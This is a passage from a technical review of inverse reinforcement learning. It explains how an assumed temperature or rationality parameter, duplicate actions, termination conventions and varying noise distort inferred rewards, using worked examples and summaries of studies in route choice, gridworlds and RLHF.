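Zhang and colleagues also proved that such traps can exist in any Markov decision process with continuous actions. They pick a state and insert a new state before each of its possible next states. In the inserted state, one range of actions leads to the original next state, and another ends the process. Adjusting the lengths of the two ranges and the final reward can give the inserted state any soft value.

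With the right adjustments, the soft-optimal policy at the chosen state can follow any distribution over actions, however bad. The ordinary optimal policy and the soft agent's choices in the other original states stay the same. Applying the construction at every original state produces a process in which the soft-optimal policy earns as little as the worst policy in the original process, while the best achievable return is unchanged.

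The theorem doesn't establish how often such traps occur naturally. The inserted states are also tuned to a particular temperature, so the same trap may not work at another. In the toy problem, lowering α to 0.2, the value used in the experiments below, removes the trap. The bad state would then need a reward above 0.54 to attract the agent.

#### Where entropy hurt and where it helped

The team compared soft actor-critic with PPO on six control tasks. PPO did better at keeping a fast vehicle on a curved path, flying a quadrotor along a track and controlling a four-legged robot. Soft actor-critic did better at balancing a two-link arm, getting around a wall and making a simulated one-legged robot hop.

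The first three tasks have moments when only a narrow range of actions works, such as when the vehicle is about to leave its path. At that point, the agent trained by soft actor-critic steers further away, towards states where many actions are about equally poor and the entropy is high. The agent trained by PPO brakes and steers back. The researchers also estimated values without entropy from the soft agent's own experience. Steering back had the higher value in these estimates, so the agent had collected the information it needed.

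The entropy bonus was useful in the wall task. PPO earned quick rewards by moving straight towards the goal, then got stuck in front of the wall. The bonus encouraged the other agent to try going around.

The two algorithms differ in more than entropy, so the comparison alone can't show that entropy caused the failures. A modified soft actor-critic gives better evidence. It ignores the entropy bonus in an action's value wherever the values with and without entropy differ greatly. The table shows average returns, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

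| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, α = 0.2 | −2004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3484 ± 324 |
| Soft actor-critic, α tuned automatically | −1552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2572 ± 901 |
| Modified version | −1250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3285 ± 958 |

The modification improved the average return on both tasks where the original had failed, although the vehicle results vary too much to be conclusive. Automatic tuning helped with the vehicle but not with the quadrotor. Automatic tuning adjusts one temperature for all states, while the modified version can drop the bonus in just the states where it is misleading.

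### Holding out a different horizon

An analyst can check for the error in the two-route example by fitting the model to tasks with one horizon and testing whether the fitted rewards predict choices in tasks with another. Refitting at twice the temperature would reveal only potential shaping, which is harmless as long as the horizon stays the same.

An analyst who has choices at two horizons can also infer the temperature from them. In the example, the log-odds for A are 3.07 at 10 steps and −3.86 at 20. A straight line through these points reaches 10 at zero steps, where only the known payment remains, so 5/α = 10 and the temperature is 0.5. This estimate doesn't depend on b or on the number of actions the analyst lists on route B, because both affect only the slope.

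The slope is harder to interpret because it equals −(b/α + ln 2) for a soft agent but −b/α for someone who gains nothing from duplicate options. The same data could therefore mean either that b is 0 and the person likes having options, or that b is 0.35 and the person doesn't care about them.

The horizon also has to vary for reasons unrelated to the person's preferences, such as an assigned starting point. If people who dislike route B tend to choose shorter trips, comparing choices across trip lengths will mix their preferences with the effect of the horizon.

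### Counting duplicate actions

Two actions are duplicates if they have the same reward and the same probabilities for the next state. In the soft model, merging m duplicates into one action and adding α ln m to its reward leaves all predictions unchanged. If the reward is fitted without restrictions, miscounting the actions therefore produces a false reward. In the two-route example, an analyst who uses the right temperature but lists only one action per step on route B infers a b of 0.35 instead of 0. At the wrong temperature, α̂ = 1, the same mistake partly cancels the invented cost, and the inferred b is 0.19.

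Duplicate actions are easy to create by accident. In many test environments, the agent can move in four directions on a grid or stay put, and moving into a wall does nothing. In a corner, three of the five actions leave the agent in place, so staying there gets a bonus of α ln 3. To check for this, one can list the distinct outcomes in each state and refit the model with duplicates merged. The predictions should stay the same, and any change in the inferred reward shows how much of it depends on the action list.

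A reward per step is especially worth checking. Ziebart and colleagues inferred a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for each road segment, which counts against routes made up of many short roads. Taxi drivers may dislike such routes, but the penalty could also be offsetting the bonus that a soft model gives to routes with more branches.

Dividing a road into more segments is harmless if the new points offer no choice, the rewards add up to the same total and there is no discounting. Barnes and colleagues applied this in reverse, merging each place that has only one exit with the place it leads to. They also split busy junctions into several smaller ones. With both changes, training was 2.7 times as fast and the accuracy hardly changed.

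The Boltzmann model on optimal values doesn't allow such splitting. In the earlier example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first road, it gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each. Ziebart and colleagues point out that such probabilities change for the return trip, because the routes branch in a different order. The soft model's probabilities are the same in both directions.

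With continuous actions, the bonus depends on the units. Measuring a steering angle in degrees instead of radians makes the range 57 times as long, which adds about 4α to the value of every step. This has no effect if all tasks have the same number of steps, but if the agent can end the task early, the change of units alone makes longer tasks more attractive.

### Examining termination

Some programs end a task by stopping and assigning the final state a value of zero. Others keep the agent in that state forever with no reward but leave all its actions available. An ordinary optimiser treats both versions the same. In a soft model with five actions, α = 1 and γ = 0.99, the second version gives the final state a value of (ln 5)/0.01, or about 161.

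Suppose reaching a goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the task, and the agent can otherwise wander without penalty, with five actions available at each step. If the program assigns the final state a value of zero, wandering forever is worth 161α, which exceeds 10 when α is above about 0.06. If the agent still has five actions after the end, it loses no bonus by finishing, so the goal remains attractive. The analyst should check what value the program gives the final state before interpreting a reward for finishing.

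Finally, one can simulate trips from the fitted model and compare their lengths with those of the real trips. This comparison can be misleading if trips with loops were removed from the data, as they were by both Ziebart and colleagues and Barnes and colleagues. A soft model gives loops some probability if the network allows them, so its simulated trips should be compared with the data before that removal. If the simulated trips are much longer than the real ones, or their average length keeps rising as the simulation's step limit increases, the rewards are probably too small for the assumed temperature.

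## Temperatures that differ across states, times or people

Every agent in the examples so far had one true temperature, but real people are less uniform. A driver may choose carefully near home and almost at random in an unfamiliar town, and will probably make more mistakes at the end of a long day. Datasets also tend to mix careful drivers with careless ones. A wrong α̂ multiplies the whole inferred reward by one number if the true temperature is constant, but if it varies across states, each state has its own scale factor, c(s) = α̂/α(s), and no single α̂ can make these factors equal.

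### Two states with different noise

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, with rewards 1 and 0 at temperature 1 in state x, and rewards 0.8 and 0 at temperature 0.25 in state y. Every action ends the process. The analyst assumes a temperature of α̂ = 0.5 in both states and fixes the second action's reward at 0, so the inferred reward of the first action is 0.5 times the log-odds of choosing it.

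| State | True reward | True temperature | Log-odds | Scale factor c(s) | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| y | 0.8 | 0.25 | 3.2 | 2 | 1.6 |

The agent has more at stake in x, but the inferred reward in y is 3.2 times the one in x. This ratio is the same at every assumed temperature, so changing α̂ wouldn't correct it. Shaping can't correct it either, because both actions in a state end the process and shaping adds the same amount to each.

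### How the error reaches earlier states

The example can be extended with an earlier state z, where the agent chooses whether to go to x or y. Neither move has a reward, and there is no discounting. The true temperature in z is 0.5, which matches the assumed temperature, but the fit is still wrong there.

1. The true soft value of x is 1 × log(exp(1) + 1) = 1.313, and that of y is 0.25 × log(exp(3.2) + 1) = 0.810.
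2. The log-odds of going to x are (1.313 − 0.810)/0.5 = 1.007, so the agent goes there 73% of the time.
3. In the fitted model, the soft value of x is 0.5 × log(exp(1) + 1) = 0.657, and that of y is 0.5 × log(exp(3.2) + 1) = 1.620.
4. To reproduce the 73%, the fit needs an extra reward D for going to x, with (D + 0.657 − 1.620)/0.5 = 1.007. This gives D ≈ 1.47.

The true difference is zero. The invented one is larger than any real reward in the example.

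The same thing happens in general. An action's advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), equals α(s) log π(a|s). A fit at α̂ replaces it with α̂ log π(a|s), which is c(s) times the true advantage. Writing out Q and shaping with φ(s) = c(s)V(s) turns the fitted reward into

c(s)·r(s,a) + γ × expected (c(s) − c(s′))·V(s′),

where s′ is the next state. The second term vanishes if the temperature is the same before and after the move. If it changes, the fit adds a false reward in proportion to the value of the next state. For the move from z to x this is (1 − 0.5) × 1.313 = 0.657, and for the move to y it is (1 − 2) × 0.810 = −0.810. The difference is again 1.47.

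The other value recursions have the same problem because they change only V. The invented difference is 1.30 with optimal values and 1.13 with the averaged backup, although an agent using the averaged backup slightly prefers y because it expects to make more mistakes in x.

Refitting at twice the temperature doesn't reveal the error, because the inferred rewards of 0.5, 1.6 and 1.47 all double, just as they would if only their scale were wrong.

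### Which conclusions survive

The fitted reward no longer ranks policies correctly. It gives a total of 1.47 to going to x and taking the worse action, and 0.8 to going to y and choosing there by coin toss, but the true totals are 0 and 0.4. The best policy is still the same under both rewards, which is to go to x and take the better action. But if the true temperature in z were above about 1.84, the fitted reward would make y the best destination at every α̂.

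*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that fitting the Boltzmann model on optimal values yields a reward with the right optimal actions if the agent gives every action some probability and, in each state, takes the optimal actions most often. This holds even if the noise varies from state to state. The inferred reward can still rank the other policies wrongly. An analyst may accept that if the goal is only for a machine to act optimally in the same environment, but not if the goal is to learn how much people care about different things.

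### Fatigue, learning and deadlines

The formula above also applies when the temperature varies over time instead of across states. Suppose a worker chooses every hour between careful work, with a reward of 1, and quick work, with a reward of 0. The temperature is 0.5 in the morning and 1 in the last hour, when the worker is tired. The log-odds of careful work fall from 2 to 1. With the assumed temperature α̂ held at 0.5, the inferred reward for careful work falls from 1 to 0.5, as if the worker had come to value it less.

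Novices' choices become less noisy with practice, so assuming a constant temperature α̂ makes their preferences seem to strengthen. If people choose more erratically just before a deadline, when their preferences may matter most, the same assumption makes those preferences seem to weaken.

A model that lets the reward change over time will fit these temperature changes as reward changes, with no sign of error. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, use the result that, for soft agents with the temperature fixed at 1, any time-varying policy that gives every action a positive probability is optimal for some time-varying reward. To choose among the many rewards that fit, they look for the one that changes least often. Their algorithm starts from the last step and extends a constant reward backwards as far as possible before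 allowing a change, which they prove gives the fewest possible changes. For the tired worker, it would find one change, at the last hour, although the reward never changed.

Comparing the inferred weights on several features can help to tell fatigue from a change in preferences. In choices with no later consequences, a higher temperature shrinks all the inferred weights by the same proportion, while a change in preferences usually alters their ratios. If a driver's inferred weights on time, tolls and left turns all halve after six o'clock, the driver is probably tired.

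The second comparison uses earlier choices about the later period. Suppose that, just before the last hour, the worker can take a known payment of 1 to skip it. The worker's temperature is still 0.5 at that point.

| What happens in the last hour | P(careful work) | P(takes the payment) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for care stays at 1, temperature rises to 1 | 73% | 35% |
| Same, but the worker doesn't foresee the fatigue | 73% | 47% |
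| Reward for care falls to 0.5, temperature stays at 0.5 | 73% | 67% |

The choices in the last hour are identical in all three cases, but the earlier choice differs because it depends on the value of that hour. To make the comparison, the analyst has to know that quick work is worth 0. The comparison also relies on the soft backup, whose bonus for noisier choices is hard to justify when the noise comes from exhaustion.

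Sometimes the analyst knows why the noise changed. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot first collects ordinary demonstrations and then asks for more, telling the person which features to attend to. The method assumes the same reward for both sets of demonstrations but gives each set its own inverse temperatures, one per feature. In the second set, the inverse temperatures are high for the features the robot asked about and low for the rest. The method assigns these values instead of estimating them, so a wrong guess about how far the person's attention shifted can distort the inferred reward.

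### Pooling people who share a reward

Mixing people with different temperatures distorts the inferred reward even in one-step choices. Suppose everyone has the same reward, but half have a temperature of 0.25 and half have a temperature of 2. If the better option is worth 1 more than the other, 80% of the pooled choices are correct. If it is worth 3 more, 91% are. The log-odds are 1.40 and 2.30, so fitting a single temperature makes the second gap appear 1.6 times as large as the first, when it is really three times as large. Nearly all the errors in both cases come from the high-temperature half.

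In a sequence of choices, people's earlier choices also sort them into different states. Suppose everyone chooses between rewards of 1 and 0 and then faces the same choice again, and the analyst records a different second state for each first choice. Of the people who got the first choice wrong, 95% are from the careless half, compared with 39% of those who got it right. The second choice is therefore correct 64% of the time in the state that follows a wrong choice and 84% of the time in the other. A pooled fit, which assumes one temperature for everyone, attributes this difference between people to the states and infers a reward difference 2.9 times as large in the state that follows a correct choice.

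If the data record who made each choice, the analyst can fit a separate reward for each person. Each inferred reward is then off by a single factor, and dividing each reward vector by its length makes them comparable.

When the data are unlabelled, one can estimate the groups too. Zhu and colleagues assume that each recorded track follows one of several rewards and one of several temperatures throughout. They prove that, with each reward centred and scaled to length 1, sufficiently long tracks determine the rewards, the temperatures and the share of each combination, provided that the environment is known and every state can be reached from every other. They also prove that a mixture with a common temperature can't reproduce one with several temperatures, even if it has as many rewards as the other has combinations. This second result depends on the fixed length, because otherwise scaled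 copies of a reward could have the same effect as different temperatures.

In simulations with two rewards and two temperatures, a model that let both vary predicted new tracks slightly better than a model with four rewards and one temperature. The median gain in log-likelihood was about 0.002 per action, which is small but adds up over tracks of 500 or 1,000 steps. When tracks had only ten steps, adding more of them improved the reward estimates but hardly helped sort tracks into groups, because ten noisy choices contain little information about who made them.

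The best model for the white storks had four rewards and three temperatures. Birds with higher temperatures tended to fly farther ahead along the route. Zhu and colleagues point to earlier studies in which the leading birds search for rising air and the others follow them. If that happened here, some of the apparent noise was purposeful exploration, and the high temperature reflects the limits of the reward model more than carelessness in the birds.

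### When some demonstrators are simply wrong

Giving each person a separate temperature doesn't always correct the reward inferred from pooled data. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, study a maximum causal entropy fit in which the analyst sets each person's temperature in advance, based on how suboptimal that person is assumed to be. They prove that the fitted reward can stay wrong by a constant amount even when the data include a nearly optimal demonstrator.

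Their proof uses a single choice between two actions, a₁ and a₂, where a₁ is really the better one. Rewards can't be negative and must sum to 1, so the gap between them lies between −1 and 1. One good demonstrator takes a₁ with probability 1 − δ, and m bad demonstrators always take a₂. Let β_g and β_b be the inverse temperatures that the analyst assigns to the good and bad demonstrators, and let σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). For any C between 0 and 1, if

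m ≥ β_g σ(β_g C) / (β_b σ(−β_b C)),

every reward that maximises the likelihood puts a₂ ahead of a₁ by at least C.

For example, if δ = 0.1, C = 0.5, and the temperature is 0.2 for the good demonstrator (β_g = 5) and 2 for the bad ones (β_b = 0.5), the condition requires 22 bad demonstrators. With that many, the fit puts a₂ ahead by 0.80. More than eight are enough to reverse the ranking, because near a gap of zero the good demonstrator influences the estimate only eight times as much as each bad one.

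A softmax agent takes the worse of two actions less than half the time, however high its temperature, so people who always take a₂ can't be noisily pursuing a reward that favours a₁. They are mistaken or want something else, so a badly chosen temperature isn't really the cause. Estimating the temperatures wouldn't help. The fit would treat the 22 unanimous people as precise and the dissenter as random, with a log-likelihood of about −0.7, compared with −15.6 for the best fit that ranks a₁ first. If everyone were a softmax agent with the same reward, wrong temperatures could change the size of the gap in this one-step choice but not its sign.

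#### Bounds instead of temperatures

Kim and colleagues propose replacing the temperature with a bound. For each demonstrator, the analyst states ε, the most by which that person's behaviour falls short of the best possible, and the method keeps every reward that satisfies all the bounds. In the example, ε is 0.1 for the good demonstrator and 1 for the bad ones, so the bad ones do not affect which rewards are kept. The good demonstrator would lose 90% of any advantage a₂ had, so that advantage can be at most 0.11. The method therefore excludes the maximum-entropy answer but keeps some rewards that favour a₂.

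The analyst still has to choose one reward from the set. Kim and colleagues pick the one that most favours the average demonstrator over a baseline policy. With a random baseline, this rule would put a₂ ahead by 0.11, because nearly all the demonstrators take it. That is much better than 0.80, but it still ranks the actions in the wrong order.

The method assumes that the bounds are true, and because they are in units of reward, the reward needs a fixed scale. One guarantee requires some weighted average of the demonstrators to be close to optimal. Another drops this requirement but needs, for every badly wrong reward, a demonstrator whose bound is nearly exact and who rules that reward out. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown and suggest treating them as settings to tune. The analyst thus replaces each person's unknown temperature with an unknown bound, which also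 covers systematic mistakes.

They tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. They measured error by how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the error fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with the bounds, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum entropy. The maximum-entropy fit used a temperature of 1 for everyone and required rewards to sum to 1 over 2,000 state-action pairs, so the reward couldn't rescale freely to suit the temperature. The experiment is good evidence that the bounds work on demonstrators with gaps in their knowledge, but it doesn't separate the effect of those gaps from the effect of a poorly chosen temperature.

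### Nested recursive logit

Transport researchers have a model in which the temperature varies by place. The economists' derivation of the soft backup, as Rawat and Rust present it, gives all the hidden payoffs one common scale. The log-sum-exp formula only needs the scale to be the same for the actions available in one state. Mai, Frejinger and Fosgerau (2015), in *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis*, therefore give each road k its own temperature μ_k, which applies to the choice of the next road a:

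V(k) = μ_k log Σ exp((v(a|k) + V(a))/μ_k).

Here v(a|k) is the reward for turning from k into a.

A separate free temperature for each of thousands of roads would be impossible to estimate, so the model calculates road k's temperature as μ_k = exp(ω·x_k), where x_k lists three features of the road and ω contains their weights. The features are the road's travel time, the number of roads one can turn into at its end, and its "link size", a measure of expected traffic used to correct for overlapping routes.

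In a model fitted to 1,832 car trips in Borlänge, Sweden, on a network of 7,459 road links, letting the temperature vary across roads raised the log-likelihood from −6,045.6 to −5,952.0 with three extra parameters. Over 40 random splits of the data, the average loss on held-out trips also fell from 3.252 to 3.204. The temperature was lower on roads with more expected traffic, and each additional exit lowered it by about 9%. Travel time had no statistically significant effect on the temperature.

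The reward weights show how much a single temperature had distorted the earlier fit.

| Feature | Weight, one temperature | Weight, varying temperature | Second ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | −3.06 | −2.14 | 0.70 |
| Left turn | −1.06 | −0.75 | 0.71 |
| U-turn | −4.53 | −3.30 | 0.73 |
| Each road link | −0.35 | −0.22 | 0.63 |
| Link size | −0.23 | −0.16 | 0.68 |

The last column is nearly constant, as it would be if the distortion had only changed the scale of the rewards. The penalty for each road link changed the most, falling by about 9% relative to travel time. An analyst who ignored the variation in this dataset would therefore have predicted routes a little worse but drawn much the same conclusions about what drivers dislike. The temperatures in the x-and-y example differ by a factor of four, whereas most of those in Borlänge probably differ by much less.

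It isn't clear that μ_k measures noise. Mai and colleagues introduced it mainly to handle overlapping routes. In the earlier example of three equally good routes, lowering the temperature where the two overlapping routes split shrinks the bonus for having both, so the separate route's share rises towards 1/2. The estimate for exits could have a similar explanation. With one temperature, the bonus for four exits is twice the bonus for two, but with the estimated effect of exits it is only about 1.7 times. Drivers may choose more carefully at large junctions, or they may gain less from extra exits than the soft backup assumes.

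### What has to stay fixed

If the reward and the temperature can both take any value in every state, one person's behaviour gives no information about the temperature, because for any positive α̂(s), the reward α̂(s) log π(a|s) fits that behaviour perfectly. Inferring the temperature requires some restriction on how the reward or the temperature varies across states.

Mai and colleagues do this by using the same reward weights on every road, so a minute of travel lowers the reward by the same amount everywhere. If drivers respond less to a minute in one place, only temperature can account for the difference. The formula for μ_k also has no constant term, which sets the temperature to 1 when all three features are zero and so fixes the units. Link size appears in both the reward and the temperature, and Mai and colleagues warn that data may not always be enough to separate its two roles,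 though the Borlänge data were.

A reward shared by several people can also help separate reward from temperature. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, multiplies the cost of each state by an inverse temperature β(s) in the trajectory model. Only the product affects behaviour, so data from one person cannot separate the cost from β(s). Lerner therefore fits several people who share the costs but differ in β(s), and builds both from a small set of features. The features are necessary because, if β(s) were free in every state, doubling a state's cost and halving everyone's β(s) there would leave the predicted behaviour unchanged. Lerner reports only a preliminary grid-world result, so the approach remains largely untested.

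*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) gives each person an inverse temperature and a personal error about the reward. The errors can describe people who are consistently wrong, which a temperature alone can't do. But adding a term to the shared reward and subtracting it from everyone's error leaves behaviour unchanged, so the analyst has to restrict the errors, for instance by assuming they average to zero. With 22 mistaken people and one good one, that assumption would again favour the majority.

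Mistakes about the reward also distort the estimated temperatures, because someone who skilfully pursues an unexpected goal looks unskilled. In *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020), wrong assumptions about people's preferences led to wrong estimates of their expertise.

An analyst who only needs to copy good behaviour can do so without inferring a reward. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) estimates how skilled each person is in each state and combines the demonstrations into one policy. For example, the method can learn dishwashing from one person and vacuuming from another. Because it infers no reward, it avoids the distortion, but it also leaves the analyst without a reward to apply in a new environment.

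A known difference in reward in each kind of state gives the most direct evidence about a temperature that varies. If the analyst knows that the options in y differ by 0.8 in reward, the observed log-odds of 3.2 give a temperature of 0.25 there, whatever happens in x. Calibration tasks can supply such differences, but they have to reproduce the conditions that change the noise. A task that people do when they are fresh gives little evidence of how they choose at the end of a shift.

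## Setting the temperature: convention, calibration and joint estimation

Every fit needs a value for α̂. The analyst can fix it by convention, measure it in tasks whose reward is known, or estimate it together with the reward. The right choice depends on whether anything else in the problem is measured in units of reward.

### Fixing the temperature at 1

An analyst who only needs rankings and ratios can set α̂ = 1, since an error that only rescales the rewards changes neither. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that reading the rewards as absolute amounts requires outside information about their scale. Without it, the inferred rewards are in units of the agent's temperature, and the analyst should say so when reporting them. In these units, a reward difference of 2 means odds of exp(2), or 7.4 to 1, in a choice with no later consequences.

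The ratio of two inferred coefficients doesn't depend on the temperature α̂ used in the fit. If a fit gives −0.2 per minute of travel and −0.5 per euro of toll, a minute is worth 0.40 euros. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring travellers' preferences, adds that such a value also requires time and cost to be unrelated to anything the model leaves out. If toll roads are better lit, for instance, drivers who seem to be paying to save time may be paying partly for the lighting.

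The convention is not enough when the model contains known payments, an unscaled prior or a short list of candidate rewards, because the analyst then needs the temperature in the same units as those quantities.

### Calibrating on known rewards

In a calibration task, the analyst tells people what each outcome is worth, watches what they choose, and finds the β that makes their choices most likely. For a one-step choice, the log-likelihood is

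β × r(chosen) − log Σ exp(β × r(c)),

where the sum runs over the available choices c. Its derivative is zero when the modelled agent earns the same average reward as the person did. For example, someone who repeatedly chooses between 1 and 0.5 and earns 0.866 on average must be taking the better option 73% of the time, which gives a temperature of 0.5.

The same rule works for sequences under the soft backup, because the known reward is then the only feature to match. The analyst solves the model at several temperatures and picks the one at which the simulated agent's average reward equals the person's. The search is easy because lowering the temperature never reduces the agent's average reward. If the person gets the maximum reward in every task, the estimated temperature is zero, and the tasks were too easy to measure the person's temperature.

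Calibration takes a lot of data. If a person gets each of n two-way choices right with probability p, the standard error of β̂ as a fraction of β is about 1/(x√(np(1 − p))), where x = ln(p/(1 − p)) is the log-odds of a correct choice. This is smallest when p is about 0.92, where it equals about 1.5/√n. Even with questions of this ideal difficulty, the standard error is about a third of β after 20 choices, and reducing it to a tenth takes about 230. Questions that are much easier or harder give less information.

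People may also be noisier in some tasks than in others, so each kind of feedback can need its own β. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare the outputs of an AI model, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) gives each comparison its own β, based on how reliable the answer is likely to be, so that doubtful answers count for less. This requires a good independent estimate of reliability. A wrong estimate would distort the inferred rewards relative to each other, as in the x-and-y example.

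### Estimating the temperature with the reward

Without calibration, the data cannot determine both the reward and the temperature. Multiplying both by the same positive number leaves the fit unchanged, so the likelihood has no single best point. For example, a careful agent with small rewards behaves exactly like an agent whose rewards and temperature are both ten times larger.

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* resolves this by assuming that the overall size of the reward is known. It studies two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and each player makes a softmax choice given how the other plays. The payoffs are linear in features, with weights θ. In the notation used here, the method works as follows:

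1. Estimate how often each player takes each action.
2. Compare each action with a reference action. The difference in their expected payoffs equals α times their log-odds, which gives equations that are linear in θ/α.
3. Solve these equations by least squares.
4. Assume a length C for θ. The estimated temperature is C divided by the length of the least-squares solution, and multiplying the solution by this temperature gives θ.

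The equations have a unique solution only if the features vary enough across actions. The players must also favour some actions over others, because uniform play is consistent with an infinite temperature or with no preferences.

The paper tested this on random games with ten actions per player, a true temperature of 2 and weights of length 1. With 10,000 observations, the average error in the weights was 0.12, compared with 0.14 for a method given the true temperature. Assuming a temperature of 1 gave an error of 0.50, and assuming 4 gave 1.04. Halving a vector of length 1 alone produces an error of 0.5, and doubling it produces an error of 1, so almost all of the additional error was in the scale of the weights.

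The method therefore requires an assumed length for θ instead of an assumed temperature. If the assumed length is wrong, the estimated temperature is wrong by the same factor. In a second test, the direction of θ stayed accurate as the assumed length ranged from a tenth of the true length to ten times it. For games with several states, the paper instead assumes the length of the weights that determine the Q-values. Q-values include future payoffs, so an analyst would have to know how much is at stake over the whole game, which is rarely easier than knowing the temperature.

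When the reward's length is fixed only by convention, the estimated temperature measures noise relative to the overall strength of the agent's preferences. The temperatures that Zhu and colleagues estimated for storks are measures of this kind. Two birds with the same inferred reward but different temperatures differ in noise relative to that reward. If their rewards differ, comparing their temperatures depends on the choice to give both rewards length 1.

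A single known difference in reward can also fix the scale, as in the x-and-y example. If several people share a reward, their choices fix only the ratios of their temperatures. For example, if one person's log-odds are 2 and another's are 1 in the same one-step choice, the second person's temperature is twice the first's, whatever the reward is. Similarly, one person's demonstrations and comparisons fix only the ratio of the two temperatures, if the noise within each kind is constant.

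### Gridworld tests of a fitted β

Ghosal and colleagues tested whether calibration improves the inferred reward. They used 10 × 10 grids with tiles of four colours and a goal in one corner, and 10% of moves went astray. They considered 1,000 rewards, each a unit vector with one number per colour. This finite set fixes the reward's scale, so the fitted reward can't be rescaled to compensate for a wrong β̂.

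Simulated people gave three kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons between two paths, and decisions about when to stop a moving robot. For each kind, the team calibrated β̂ on four randomly chosen known rewards, using five pieces of feedback per reward. They then inferred an unknown reward from five more pieces and compared the fitted β̂ with a default of 1 and the true β.

Regret here is the true reward lost by following the policy that is best for the posterior mean reward. It is 0 if that policy does as well as the best possible one and 1 if it does no better than acting at random. When the simulated people were noisier than β = 1, the fitted β gave much lower regret than the default and did about as well as the true β. For less noisy people, the default did almost as well as the fitted and true values.

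In the less noisy case, however, the default still gave a larger error in the reward values. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that the inferred reward differed from the true one by a constant, which needn't affect behaviour. But *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* notes that adding a constant is harmless only if the length of the task is fixed or otherwise controlled, and here reaching the goal ends the task. Averaging may be a better explanation. If β̂ is too low, the posterior spreads over many candidate rewards. Each is a vector of length 1, but the average of such vectors is shorter than 1 when they point in different directions. For instance, two candidates that lie 60 degrees on either side of the true reward average to a vector with the right direction and half the length. This average has a large error but the same optimal policy as the true reward.

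#### The user study

Seven people then gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. The demonstrations were deliberately difficult, because the game ran at six steps a second and the marker kept sliding in its last direction if the player did nothing. The comparisons had no time limit. The team held out each reward in turn and tried to infer it using β̂ calibrated on the other four.

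Fitting β̂ reduced regret for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was clearest when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). These p-values are probably too small, because the 35 trials came from only seven people and each person's trials shared calibration data.

The last result arises because a program that chooses its own questions also uses β̂ to predict which answer will be most informative. In simulations where demonstrations were very noisy (β = 0.1) and comparisons very reliable (β = 10), using the right β to choose the questions mattered most. When the default was too high for all three kinds of feedback, using the right β to interpret the answers mattered more. Comparisons can also be more informative than demonstrations when both are equally noisy,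 because a very noisy demonstrator often does something that reveals little, while a comparison can be limited to two options that distinguish between the candidate rewards.

### Is it safer to underestimate rationality?

Ghosal and colleagues advise analysts who can't estimate β accurately to err on the low side, which means assuming too high a temperature. They justify this advice with three propositions, only one of which gives it solid support.

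According to Proposition 1, if the person chooses optimally, the true reward maximises the likelihood at every β̂. But the proof maximises only the numerator of the softmax probability, exp(β̂ × r(chosen)), and drops the sum in the denominator, which also depends on the reward.

Suppose there are two options, whose true rewards are 0.8 and 0.6, and one rival candidate gives them rewards of 0.6 and −0.8. Both candidates have length 1. An optimal person takes the first option. The numerator is larger for the true reward, but the likelihood depends on the gap, which is 0.2 under the true reward and 1.4 under the rival. At β̂ = 1 the likelihoods are 0.55 and 0.80. The rival wins at every positive β̂, so the proposition is false as stated. (The proof also assumes that if an option is the best one under the true reward, no other candidate gives that option a higher reward. That doesn't follow either.)

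More data doesn't necessarily help. Imagine a perfectly consistent driver with a weight of 0.6 on saving time and 0.8 on avoiding tolls. In nine out of ten choices, both routes are toll-free and one saves a unit of time. In the tenth, one route saves a unit of time and the other avoids a unit of tolls. The driver always takes the faster route in the first kind of choice and the toll-free route in the second. The analyst knows that the weight vector has length 1.

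| Assumed β̂ | Inferred weight, time | Inferred weight, tolls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| 2.9 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.86 |

At any β̂ below 2.9, the inferred reward ranks time above tolls, although the driver gives up time to avoid tolls whenever possible. A low β̂ implies frequent mistakes, so the fit accounts for the driver's consistency in the common choice by putting a very large weight on time. Underestimating a careful person's rationality therefore distorts the inferred reward.

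According to Proposition 2, confidence in the inferred reward grows with β̂, but the proof compares only the extremes. At β̂ = 0 the posterior equals the prior, and as β̂ goes to infinity it rules out every reward under which the observed choice isn't the best. In between, confidence can rise and then fall. In the two-option example with equal priors, the probability of the rival is 50% at β̂ = 0, 61% at 2 and 53% at 10, and it approaches 50% as β̂ increases further.

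Proposition 3 is the one that supports the advice. Under the true reward, a choice that falls short of the best option has a likelihood of at most exp(−β̂ × shortfall). For a shortfall of 0.5, this limit is 0.61 at β̂ = 1 and 0.007 at β̂ = 10. A rival reward that favours the mistaken choice can give it a likelihood close to 1, so at β̂ = 10 a single mistake can favour the rival over the true reward by about 150 to 1. Overestimating the rationality of a person who makes mistakes is therefore dangerous, as the simulations confirmed.

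Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, also found that overestimating rationality can be harmful. They simulated people choosing which kind of feedback to give and varied how rational that choice was. Robots had high regret when they assumed the person had chosen the kind of feedback deliberately but the person hadn't. However, the true value of the rationality parameter didn't always give the lowest regret.

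#### The advice in soft sequential models

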